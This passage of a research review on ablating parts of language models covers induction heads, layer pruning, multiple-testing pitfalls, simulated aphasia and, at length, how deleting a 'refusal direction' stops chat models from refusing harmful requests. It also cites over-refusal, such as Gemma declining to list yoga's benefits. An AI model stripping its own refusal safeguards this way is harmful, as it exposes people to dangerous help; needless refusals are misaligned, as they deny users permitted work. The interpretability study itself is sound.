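Suppose an ablation reduced R by 1. With normal labels, the preference would fall to about 4.4, and the model would still usually be right. With swapped labels, it would fall to −0.65, and the model would go back to using the words' ordinary meaning. Accuracy against the true labels would therefore rise a lot after wrong examples and hardly change after right ones. GPT-J shows this pattern, which requires only that two influences add together, without either suppressing the other.

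Removing these heads should lower accuracy when the labels mean nothing, because P is then zero and the model can rely only on the examples. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) had Llama-3-8B label letter sequences "Foo" or "Bar" according to whether they repeated. After ten examples, the intact model scored 91.3%. Ablating the 1% of heads that behaved most like induction heads lowered this to 59.7%, not far above chance, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 85.9%.

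Competition is not the whole story in newer models. Gao and Gao also found heads, which they call brakes, whose removal increases P. Their combined effect grew from 1.7 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 4.0 in one with 8 billion, as the models became better at following swapped labels. On a test with swapped labels, removing a brake and removing a copying head would both push the model toward the true answer. Arbitrary labels can help to tell them apart. On such labels, removing 20 copying heads from Qwen3-4B lowered the preference for the right answer by 0.74, while removing 24 brakes raised it by 1.39. (Those brakes mainly oppose whichever label came last.)

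### One bad example among good ones

In some tasks, following a wrong example is an error under either scoring method. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) asked models to work out a hidden arithmetic operation from several examples, one of which used a different operation. The correct operation is the one most of the examples use. Models perform at chance on this task without examples, so they have no stored answer to use instead.

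Across the arithmetic task and one with invented words, a single bad example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points. When it turned a right answer into a wrong one on the arithmetic task, Qwen3-4B's answer matched the bad example's operation 81% of the time. Masking the five to ten late heads whose support for the correct operation fell most when the bad example was present raised accuracy. The relative gain was up to 10.3% in the smallest model and about 1% to 4% in the other three. Masking random heads made every model worse. Choosing ten heads on the invented-word task and masking them on the arithmetic task gives a fairer estimate of the benefit, and this improved accuracy by an average of 3.8%.

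Some of these heads give too much weight to a wrong example, but removing them is a weak remedy. The model probably uses some of the same heads to learn the operation from the other examples.

### Text that contradicts stored knowledge

A similar competition arises when a passage in the prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes earlier work in which six models gave answers that departed from what they had learned in over 60% of cases, even when the passage before the question was unrelated. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports that in models that also process images, a few heads in the upper layers push the answer toward what is in the picture, while MLPs reinforce stored knowledge. This is consistent with the GPT-J results, where zeroing the late heads restored the true label more often and zeroing the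 late MLPs did not.

Some researchers have therefore proposed that models contain "context heads" and "memory heads", and that removing context heads would increase the influence of stored knowledge, and vice versa. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) tested how stable these roles are by zeroing parts of a Gemma model under three kinds of conflict. Half of the most influential context heads in one kind of conflict became memory heads in another. Removing all the attention heads in a layer increased the influence of stored knowledge in all three kinds of conflict for only six of the model's 26 layers. Removing a layer's MLP did so for only one.

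False induction heads did better than this, since removing heads chosen on a toy dataset helped on most of the real datasets. But the prompts in all these datasets had the same layout, a list of items with their labels. A head that works against the right answer in one kind of prompt may support it in another. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also notes that the effects of several such interventions don't necessarily add up.

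## Gains from removing layers, weight components or random directions

Before removing the five heads from GPT-J, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt had an idea of what the heads were doing. Researchers found most reported gains without such an idea, by removing each part of a model in turn, often to make the model smaller, and seeing a score go up. Some of these gains are large, but so far none requires a suppressor to explain it, and some may be luck.

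### Translation heads and weak weight components

An early example is *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), in which Michel, Levy and Neubig studied a transformer that translates English into French. They removed the 96 attention heads of its encoder, the half that reads the English sentence, one at a time. Only eight removals changed the translation score by a statistically significant amount, and four of those eight raised it slightly. At their 1% threshold, about one in 96 useless heads would appear significant by chance, so chance doesn't explain all eight. They concluded that most heads are redundant, adding little given the rest of the trained model, and did not claim that the four heads had been suppressing anything.

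Sharma, Ash and Misra removed something smaller than a head in *The Truth is in There* (2023). Any weight matrix W is a sum of simple components,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each component reads the input along one direction v, writes along one direction u, and has a strength σ. The sum runs from the strongest component to the weakest. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), keeps the strongest components of one matrix and deletes the rest. In GPT-J, deleting about 99% of the components of one MLP matrix near the end of the model raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from about 13% to 24%.

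To find out what the weak components did, the researchers ran the model with only those components in the matrix. It tended to produce either a very common word or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as another city when the question asked for a city. They suggested that the strong and weak components favor different answers and that the full matrix mixes the two into a wrong one. The gains were largest for facts that appear rarely in the training text, which fits this explanation because the model would have learned those answers least well. On this account, the weak components promote competing answers, much like the late heads in GPT-2 Small that promote "and" and "a" over the names of capital cities.

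### Removing whole layers

More recent work removes entire layers. The residual stream then skips the removed layer unchanged, which is equivalent to zero-ablating all the layer's heads and its MLP at once. The usual aim is speed, since removing each layer from a model of around 30 layers cuts computation by about 3%.

Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *TELL-TALE*, removed layers to raise scores instead. Their procedure tries deleting each layer in turn, permanently deletes the one whose absence gives the highest accuracy on a validation set, and then starts again with the smaller model. It stops once accuracy has fallen too far. Here are some of their results, in percent:

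| Model | Test | Intact | Best version | Layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K-Hard (arithmetic word problems) | 39.0 | 59.0 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K-Hard | 43.8 | 61.8 | 2 |
| Lucie 7B | MMLU (exam questions with four choices) | 13.0 | 54.0 | 8 |
| Lucie 7B | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 53.0 | 74.0 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.4 | 80.6 | 4 |

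Deleting one layer of Llama raised its score on an arithmetic test by 20 points when the prompt contained no worked examples. When Naim and colleagues gave the intact model eight worked examples, it scored 60.7% on the same test, and no removal improved on that. So a few examples made up for whatever harm the layer had been doing.

One possible explanation is the form of the answers. The model had 200 tokens in which to reason and give its result in a set format, so a long or badly formatted solution could be marked wrong even if the arithmetic was sound. Consistent with this, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 79.3% for the intact Llama on the full GSM8K test. In Naim's second evaluation, again without examples, the intact model scored 43%, and removing two layers raised that to 58.5%. Pruning was probably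 recovering some of the performance lost to the test conditions.

Lucie's 13% on MMLU is stranger, because random guessing among four choices would score 25%, and so would always answering "A" if the correct letters are evenly spread. A model is unlikely to score much lower than that unless many of its answers aren't one of the four letters. In these tests it could write only one token, so an answer that began with any other word counted as wrong. Removing eight layers may have raised Lucie's score simply by making it more likely to start with a letter, without improving its knowledge of the exam subjects.

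Format can't fully explain these gains. Even with worked examples, removing one layer raised Llama's score on competition mathematics problems from 44% to 49%, and removing five raised its score on a logic test from 70% to 83.6%.

Naim and colleagues attribute the gains to some layers being bottlenecks. They trained classifiers to predict the correct answer from the residual stream after each layer and used them to estimate how much information about the answer the stream contained. The estimate dropped sharply at several layers, and deleting the layers their procedure had chosen raised it at the next layer. But deleting every layer where it dropped gave very poor results, so some of the drops must be useful. A layer may also cause a drop without losing information, by rewriting it in a form that later layers can use but the classifier can't.

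Another possible explanation is that a layer that hurts one task helps with others. Removing Llama's third layer helped most with word problems, but removing early layers brought accuracy on commonsense questions close to zero. However, Naim and colleagues also trained a small transformer only to predict the values of linear functions, and some of its layers still made the predictions worse, which a compromise between tasks can't explain.

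### Other measures, other verdicts

On ordinary text, removing a layer seems only to make a model's predictions worse. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) deleted layers from Llama-2-7B one at a time and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. The intact model's perplexity was 5.47. Removing any of the 31 layers they tested raised it by at least 0.22, though for 21 of them the increase was less than 0.5. This model is older than Naim's, so the comparison is loose. Still, the result suggests that a layer can hurt performance on a particular test while helping on average, as L10H7 does in GPT-2 Small.

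The choice of measure also changes which layers look dispensable. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026), a search optimized for low perplexity removed a quarter of a Llama model's layers and left it with 54.4% accuracy on WinoGrande, a test with two choices per question. The search had removed middle layers that the model needs for WinoGrande. With two methods that removed a block of deep layers instead, accuracy stayed at about 70%. With a search optimized for task accuracy, it was 67.6%.

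Even two tests of the same skill can disagree. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed only the attention part of layers, leaving the MLPs in place. Two of their eight datasets, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2, ask whether a snippet of a film review is positive or negative. Removing one attention layer had these effects:

| Model | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
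| Llama-2 7B | 62.3% → 78.0% | 49.4% → 49.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.8% → 77.7% | 68.9% → 79.0% |

If the layer removed from Mistral had been suppressing its judgment of reviews, both of its scores should have risen. Tropeano and colleagues note that scores fluctuated mostly on datasets with short labels. They suspect that the noise from pruning affects predictions of one or two tokens more than longer ones, where it would average out.

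A shift in the model's decision criterion would also explain the pattern. If a model calls too many reviews positive on one dataset but is well balanced on the other, a push toward "negative" will raise its score on the first and lower its score on the second. Llama-2's SST-2 results hint at such a shift. Its score was 49.1% with one attention layer removed and exactly the same with 4, 8, 12 and 16 removed, which is hard to explain unless the model was giving nearly every review the same label. Settling the question would require the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each label.

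### Damage that common benchmarks miss

A layer can also look unnecessary because the test hardly depends on it. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models and then retrained them on answers the intact models had written. Llama kept nearly 90% of its accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks but only 63.4% of its performance on tasks where it had to write a solution, a program or a summary.

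Retraining the pruned models on GSM8K problems recovered only part of their lost score on that test. Llama's score fell from 79.3% to 0.9% after pruning and rose to 51.5% after retraining. Mistral, which originally scored 46.1%, reached only 11.3% after retraining. Minitron, a public model made by removing half the layers of a Llama model and then training it on about 94 billion more tokens, scored 23.9%, but it differs from the other models in too many ways for a clean comparison.

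Part of the loss is in basic skills. Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers and tested the models on arithmetic such as (7 + 5) − 6, scoring only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama caused many errors, even though the model answered without a chain of reasoning that could go wrong. Removing layer 23 of Qwen led to programs with many unmatched brackets.

Removing layers harms long reasoning most. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from two models that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU declined only gradually as more layers were removed. Its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that can take thousands of tokens to solve, fell sharply after the first layer and was near zero once a tenth of the layers were missing. The damage depends on which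 layers are removed. Averaged over three ways of choosing them, Qwen solved 45% of the AIME24 problems with one layer missing and 15% with two, when allowed up to 8,192 tokens for thinking.

A little arithmetic shows how a test can miss this. If a model gets each step of an argument right 99.9% of the time, it will complete 200 steps without an error 82% of the time. If pruning lowers the figure for each step to 99%, the model completes all 200 only 13% of the time, while a question that takes one step shows a drop of less than a point. (Real models can notice and correct mistakes, so this exaggerates.)

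Many of the pruned models repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same long phrase at least ten times. By this measure, 30% of the intact s1.1-7B's answers looped, compared with 83% after a common pruning method removed one layer. On one problem, the model correctly found that the prime it needed was 17, then repeatedly wrote that 17 divides 83521 − 17.

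Retraining removed nearly all the loops, but accuracy on hard problems stayed well below its original level in most cases, so measuring only looping would have overstated the recovery. On the problem about primes, the retrained model wrote a fluent solution based on the wrong prime, 11.

### The best of a thousand heads

All these studies try many removals and report the best, which produces apparent gains even when no removal really helps. Suppose a researcher removes a model's 1,000 heads one at a time and scores each version on the same 500 questions. Suppose also that each removal only disturbs the model, changing 25 answers (5%), and that each change is as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

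The net change for one head is then the sum of 25 coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. It averages zero, with a standard deviation of √25 = 5 answers, or one percentage point. A gain of 15 or more answers requires at least 20 corrections and at most 5 spoiled answers. The probability of that is about 0.002 for any particular head, but among 1,000 heads we should expect about two such gains, and the chance of at least one is 87%.

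So the best head will typically appear to improve the model by about 3 points, even though it doesn't. A researcher who then looked at its attention pattern would probably find a way to interpret it.

The simplest protection is to test the chosen head on new questions. If removing it has no real benefit, the expected gain there is zero, and another 3-point gain would occur only about once in 500 tries. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter made this check with SmolLM3, which is why that gain is credible. But held-out questions don't improve the search. A head whose removal has a real benefit of 2 points could easily be passed over for a useless one that scored higher by chance, and the researcher would then find no gain on the new questions and give up.

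The alternative is to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction, the crudest and most common method, divides the usual significance threshold of 5% by 1,000. Removing a head would then have to add at least 21 correct answers, or 4.2 points, to count as significant. Chance would rarely produce a gain that large, but a removal with a true benefit of 2 points would rarely reach it either. More questions help with both problems. With 2,000 instead of 500, the standard deviation falls to half a point, and the largest gain expected from chance alone falls to about 1.6 points.

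The example assumes that the heads' effects are independent. If many removals affect the answers to the same questions, there are effectively fewer than 1,000 tries, so the gain expected from chance is smaller.

A search over layers has far fewer candidates, but each removal disturbs more answers. If removing a layer changed 20% of 500 answers at random, the standard deviation of the change in score would be 2 points, and the best of 32 layers would gain about 4 by chance. Removing most layers does real harm, which leaves less room for luck, but gains of a point or two, like Llama's on ARC-Challenge, should still be treated with caution. Naim and colleagues report standard deviations of no more than 0.35 points over five repetitions, but those figures cover variation in decoding and sampling. The choice of 500 test questions gives a score near 50% a standard error of 2.2 points. The gains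 persisted when they split the data differently, and the procedure chose nearly the same layers from 500 examples as from 1,000, which is more reassuring.

The largest gains are too big to be due to chance. Llama-2's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes rose by 15.7 points, or 167 of 1,066 reviews. But a significance test can't show whether the removed part was suppressing correct answers, or whether removing it changed the model's decision criterion or improved the format of its answers.

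### A second removal that seems to undo the first

Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage, most often from a stroke. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers tried to produce a similar impairment in 11 language models by removing attention heads, and then to reverse it by removing something else.

They asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, as clinicians had asked patients to do. A classifier, trained mainly on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers, sorted the answers into five classes. Three were kinds of aphasic speech, including Broca's aphasia, which is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's, which is fluent but makes little sense. The other two were healthy speech and "scrambles", meaning output that no patient would produce, such as endless loops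 and stray brackets.

To create a lesion, a search zeroed heads until the classifier gave the desired kind of speech a probability above 50%. It then restored every head it could without losing that result. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts. For example, with 101 heads zeroed, Llama-2-13B could still answer that it knew the story of Cinderella but could no longer tell it.

For each kind of aphasia, the researchers also computed a direction by subtracting the model's average residual stream on healthy speakers' transcripts from its average on patients' transcripts. They used directional ablation to remove this direction from the lesioned model after every layer. In a separate test, they added a vector in the opposite direction at a single layer. As controls, they did the same with random directions.

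| Second intervention | Lesions undone |
|---|---|
| Matched direction deleted | 53 of 54 |
| Random direction deleted (three directions tried) | 50 or 51 of 54 |
| Push against matched direction | 95% of pushes |
| Push along random direction of the same size | 91% of pushes |

In the first row, 52 of the 53 answers counted as "undone" were scrambled, which is worse than the aphasic output they replaced. "Undone" means only that the classifier no longer assigned the answer to the intended kind of aphasia. So although the result resembles a Sprague effect, it doesn't show that the deleted direction had been suppressing normal speech.

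The test was so easy to pass because even a small disturbance could undo most lesions. Deleting a random direction undid more than nine in ten. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, like that of Llama-2-7B, such a direction typically accounts for about 1/64 of the vector's length, so each deletion changes little, though it is repeated after every layer. The lesions were fragile because the search that produced them stopped only when restoring any one head would bring the classifier's probability down to 50% or less. Each new word also depends on the words before it, so one changed word early in the story can change everything after it.

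Few states of a model produce aphasic speech, so almost any further change will end it, but very few changes will happen to produce healthy speech. An experimenter who counts how often a second removal makes the first deficit disappear is therefore mostly measuring how fragile the deficit was. Evidence of release from suppression would require the lost ability to return, and to do so much more often after removing the matched direction than after removing random ones. Sprague's cats did regain a specific ability, and only some second lesions restored it.

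The matched direction does carry some information about aphasia. When the researchers added it to intact models, human experts often recognized the intended kind of speech, even in answers to new prompts. So adding a direction can be a good way to produce a behavior even when removing it is not a specific cure for a lesion that causes similar behavior.

The lesions were less specific to particular kinds of aphasia than the search results suggested. When the researchers gave the models with Broca's and Wernicke's lesions other prompts, only 1 of 184 scorable answers showed the intended kind of speech. Most of the lesions damaged language in general. The search had tried many combinations of heads against a single answer and found a combination that fit it, just as the search over 1,000 useless heads finds one that fits 500 questions.

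### Whether lesioned models resemble patients

Researchers disagree about whether damaged language models resemble people with aphasia. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed weights in five models of about a billion parameters and scored 112,426 outputs for the symptoms clinicians look for. Every symptom appeared, but in proportions largely unlike those in patients. The effects of some lesions looked more like one type of aphasia than another, but Roll and colleagues think such matches can hide big differences in how many symptoms there are and which ones occur together. They conclude that patterns of aphasia depend heavily on how the human brain learns and processes language.

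In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion using a narrower task. They added random noise to the weights of one layer of LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, and had it name the pictures in a standard clinical test. For 79.5% of 278 patients, some noise setting matched the patient's rates of all seven kinds of response, such as correct names, related words and invented words. The model rarely confused words that merely sound alike, a common error among the patients.

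The two results don't directly contradict each other, because one concerns many symptoms across several language tasks and the other concerns single words. But Yang and colleagues chose each patient's match from 4,000 settings, each run 50 times. They compared the matches with a random baseline and found that overlap in the separate error rates wasn't enough to explain them, so the matches aren't pure luck. The comparison doesn't show whether a setting chosen to fit a patient's naming errors would also predict that patient's errors on a different test.

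## Removing the refusal direction from chat models

In most of the cases so far, researchers removed part of a network without knowing whether it inhibited anything. Refusal is different because developers add it on purpose. They start with a language model that will continue almost any text, then train it to hold conversations and turn down harmful requests. Something in the resulting chat model must stop it from answering those requests, but it isn't obvious what. The model may block an answer, or it may just score a refusal higher than an answer.

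Most work on this question starts from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the average residual stream at the end of harmful and harmless prompts:

r = average on harmful requests − average on harmless requests

The difference varies with layer and position, so the version that best controls refusal while changing little else is used as the model's refusal direction.

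"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested the effect of deleting the refusal direction, a method called directional ablation, on 100 new harmful requests. The intact models refused nearly all of these requests, and the ablated models refused fewer. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

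In the largest model of each family, removing the refusal direction moved scores for general knowledge, school science and arithmetic by at most 1.5 points, some up and some down. So refusal doesn't seem to hold back the models' general ability. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where all five scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss.

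These experiments show that the direction controls refusal, but they don't show what it represents. As Arditi and colleagues acknowledge, it could stand for "harm" or "danger". In that case, deleting it might stop refusals because the model no longer represents the request as dangerous, and there would be no reason to think that refusal had been suppressing an answer.

### Harmfulness and refusal

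Later work suggests that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few formatting tokens later. The most informative cases were the model's mistakes, when it accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the end of the request, the activations for these mistakes clustered by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the prompt they clustered by whether the model refused.

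Zhao and colleagues then added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the residual stream along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally didn't. This is good evidence that the two directions differ. It is weaker evidence that pushing along the refusal direction left the model's judgment of harm unchanged, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, and the refusal direction may have favored it for that reason.

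Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested judgment more directly. Deleting the refusal direction from OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero but left its moral judgment score almost unchanged (0.73 against 0.75). So the model didn't stop refusing simply because it could no longer recognize harm.

To test what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson took the parts of OLMo-3's residual stream that carry moral content and swapped them between matched requests. Swapping more of this content shifted the model's moral judgments further, but it shifted refusal no further than swapping a single direction representing harm. This suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to a fairly narrow signal, though the experiment used only 42 pairs of requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal seemed to depend on moral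 content more broadly.

*HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that the overall structure is similar across five model families. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) proposes a similar division for political topics between detecting sensitive content and responding to it, with a learned routing step connecting the two.

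### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues looked only at harmful requests, but chat models also decline questions that are incomplete or that ask for something the model can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, the values were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0.

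Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more information. Removing a direction was more selective. Removing the one for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

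Geometry could explain why addition and deletion differ. Suppose two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Pushing the stream 10 units along one also moves it 5 units along the other, so a hard enough push along either will raise both. But deleting one leaves 75% of any signal that lies along the other (1 − 0.5² = 0.75). Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they broke the stream down into smaller features, with many active in all kinds of refusal and others only in particular kinds.

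The topics of the prompts may account for some of the differences between directions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to control for topic by using pairs of prompts that differ only in the reason for declining. It computes separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests.

Even for harmful requests, the refusal direction is not unique. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for directions by optimizing their effect on refusal instead of averaging activations. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), this revealed cones of directions that can all control refusal. One direction may therefore be enough to control refusal even though the model represents it with several. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that a single direction separates refusal from general abilities less cleanly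 in models that reason at length before answering.

### A rival response or a suppressed answer

These results don't establish what happens to the answer when a model refuses. One possibility is rivalry, in which training has raised the scores of openings such as "I can't" above those of anything else the model might have written. The other is suppression, in which the model has started to prepare an answer and the refusal signal suppresses it, much as L10H7 lowers the score of a repeated word.

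If refusal suppresses an answer, the answer's content should appear in the middle layers and then weaken as the refusal signal grows. Deleting the refusal direction should prevent that weakening. If refusal competes with the answer instead of suppressing it, the answer's content may or may not appear in those layers, but its strength shouldn't depend on the refusal signal.

The final probabilities can't show which of these accounts is correct. In this example with invented numbers, the model has two possible openings, one that refuses and one that answers.

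| Account | Refusal direction | Logit of refusing | Logit of answering | Probability of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Present | 4 | 2 | 12% |
| Rivalry | Deleted | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Suppression | Present | 2 | 0 | 12% |
| Suppression | Deleted | 2 | 4 | 88% |

Deleting the direction has the same effect on behavior in both cases, but the answer's logit rises only if the direction was suppressing it. In a real model, researchers would also have to compare that logit with the logits of unrelated words, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

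Finding no answer content in the middle layers wouldn't rule out inhibition altogether, because refusal could stop the model from starting an answer. Models also write one token at a time, so even a model that is going to answer an open question may have prepared little more than the first few words before it replies.

The best evidence that refusing and answering compete comes from a test in which the models usually answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the same questions in open and multiple-choice form. The questions came from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Llama refused about 10% of the open questions, but both models almost always picked a letter when they had options. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they had refused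 in open form as on the rest. So the models could often pick the right answer to questions they had refused, and multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to whether a model would refuse in ordinary use.

Epifantsev and colleagues tracked Llama's predictions across its layers with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. On open-ended questions that Llama tended to refuse, "I", the usual first word of its refusals, became gradually more likely from about layer 11. On the multiple-choice versions, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of "I" stayed close to zero.

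They then ablated the ten heads that most strongly promoted the answer letters. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. This looks like competition, which needn't involve suppression. If the logits of all four letters fell by about 2, "I" would gain roughly that much probability even if its own logit stayed the same.

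However, these heads can't be the main reason that Llama answers multiple-choice questions. They are in layers 24 to 31, and the refusal signal was already weak at layer 11, where the stream's cosine similarity to the refusal direction was less than 0.04 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.11 to 0.12 for the same questions in open form. In Qwen, ablating the corresponding heads didn't bring refusal back.

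Epifantsev and colleagues also deleted the refusal direction while the models answered multiple-choice questions, and the probability of the correct letter hardly changed. This is at most weak evidence against suppression, because there was little refusal signal to delete on those questions, so any suppression would have been weak as well. The researchers did not track the content of an answer while a model was refusing an open question, which is where the two accounts differ most.

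*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) looks inside a model during refusals, but tracks only the words of the refusal. In 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, "sorry" first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23. The paper cautions that this doesn't show where the model decides to refuse. The model had already begun its reply by the time "sorry" came up, so it could have decided much earlier.

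Other studies show that models retain information they refuse to state. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied questions that models often refuse to answer, such as the average IQ of a country. They gave models a neutral sentence that only named the country, then trained probes on the residual stream to predict the number the model would give if it did answer. For countries, the correlation between the probes' predictions and the models' answers could exceed 0.8, though the answers may well be wrong. The models weren't refusing anything when they processed the neutral sentences, so this shows that they retain the information, but not that they compute an answer and then suppress it.

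Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found something closer to suppression when they told models not to mention a concept. The models avoided the word, but probes could still recover the concept from their activations, and it still influenced what they wrote. This makes suppression more plausible for refusals too. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an instruction to avoid a concept usually has to name it, so the model has to process it anyway, while a refused question usually doesn't contain its own answer.

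### Inhibition added over an intact ability

Work on toxic language gives a more detailed idea of how training can inhibit a behavior without removing the ability behind it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Medium to write less toxic text using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely. On prompts that tend to elicit very toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

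Before this training, the researchers had found MLP units that promote insults and swear words. Each unit has a vector k that determines when it activates and a vector v that it writes:

output = σ(x · k)v

Here x is the residual stream and σ is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into something close to zero. Training barely altered k or v for these units. In fact, it barely altered any of the model's weights. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift δ in the stream:

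(x + δ) · k = x · k + δ · k

If x · k is 2 and δ · k is −4, their sum is −2, and the unit writes almost nothing. The unit still works, but the stream no longer activates it.

This is inhibition in a broad sense, but it may not involve a suppressor as defined earlier, because a shift that is the same for every prompt wouldn't be a response to toxic content. Lee and colleagues measured the shift on prompts chosen to elicit toxicity, so it's unclear how much the shift depends on the prompt.

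A later paper, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), found that bypassing these units explains only a small part of the improvement. It took several models from before the training and set their toxic units to the activity levels they had afterward. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the drop must come from changes elsewhere. The finding that the toxic units survive training still stands.

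Training a model to refuse could similarly leave its knowledge in place and add something that changes how it responds. Shrivastava and Holtzman found that probes trained on a model before it learned to refuse sometimes also worked on the chat version, which suggests that training left some of the relevant representations intact. Refusal itself seems to be mostly new. Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3's refusal direction with its closest counterpart before chat training and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155. Chance might produce about 0.07, so the earlier model had at most a weak precursor.

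Refusal also differs from reduced toxicity because a chat model that refuses has learned a new response, whereas Lee's model continued the text with something less offensive. The new response could compete with an answer whether or not training also added suppression.

### Heads or directions

Directional ablation can greatly reduce refusal, but removing a few attention heads often leaves it intact. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) ranked heads as safety-critical by their attention to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Zeroing up to 20 of these heads changed at most one refusal in each of three models.

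A head can attend to the system prompt without influencing refusal much, so the results depend on how heads are ranked. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) ranked heads by their measured effect rather than by attention, and found that a single head had a large effect in one older model.

The number of heads matters too. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) traces part of the refusal process in three models to a "gate" head in the middle layers, which helps start a refusal, and a set of later heads that amplify the signal. Phi-4-mini refused all 30 test requests both normally and without the gate head, but only 18 when Frank intervened on 26 heads across several layers. A similar intervention in Gemma-2-2B reduced refusals only from 30 to 29.

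The gate head is easy to overlook because it has little direct effect on the output. In Qwen3-8B, it ranked 292nd out of 1,152 heads by direct contribution to refusal, but removing it weakened five of the six later heads that Frank tested. MLPs also contribute to refusal, so attention heads don't fully account for it.

Refusal can survive the removal of many parts of a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 parts each add 0.25 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 6. The total is normally 10. Removing one part reduces it to 9.75 and removing ten reduces it to 7.5, so the model still refuses either way. Deleting the direction that all 40 parts write along reduces the total to zero, and the model stops refusing. Self-repair would make refusal even harder to remove by deleting heads one at a time.

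Failing to change refusal by removing heads therefore doesn't contradict Arditi's result. The model also doesn't need to have a single refusal component for removing a direction to work.

### False refusals

A chat model that refuses fewer harmful requests is normally less safe. But chat models also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. These mistakes are called false refusals or over-refusals, and reducing them is an improvement.

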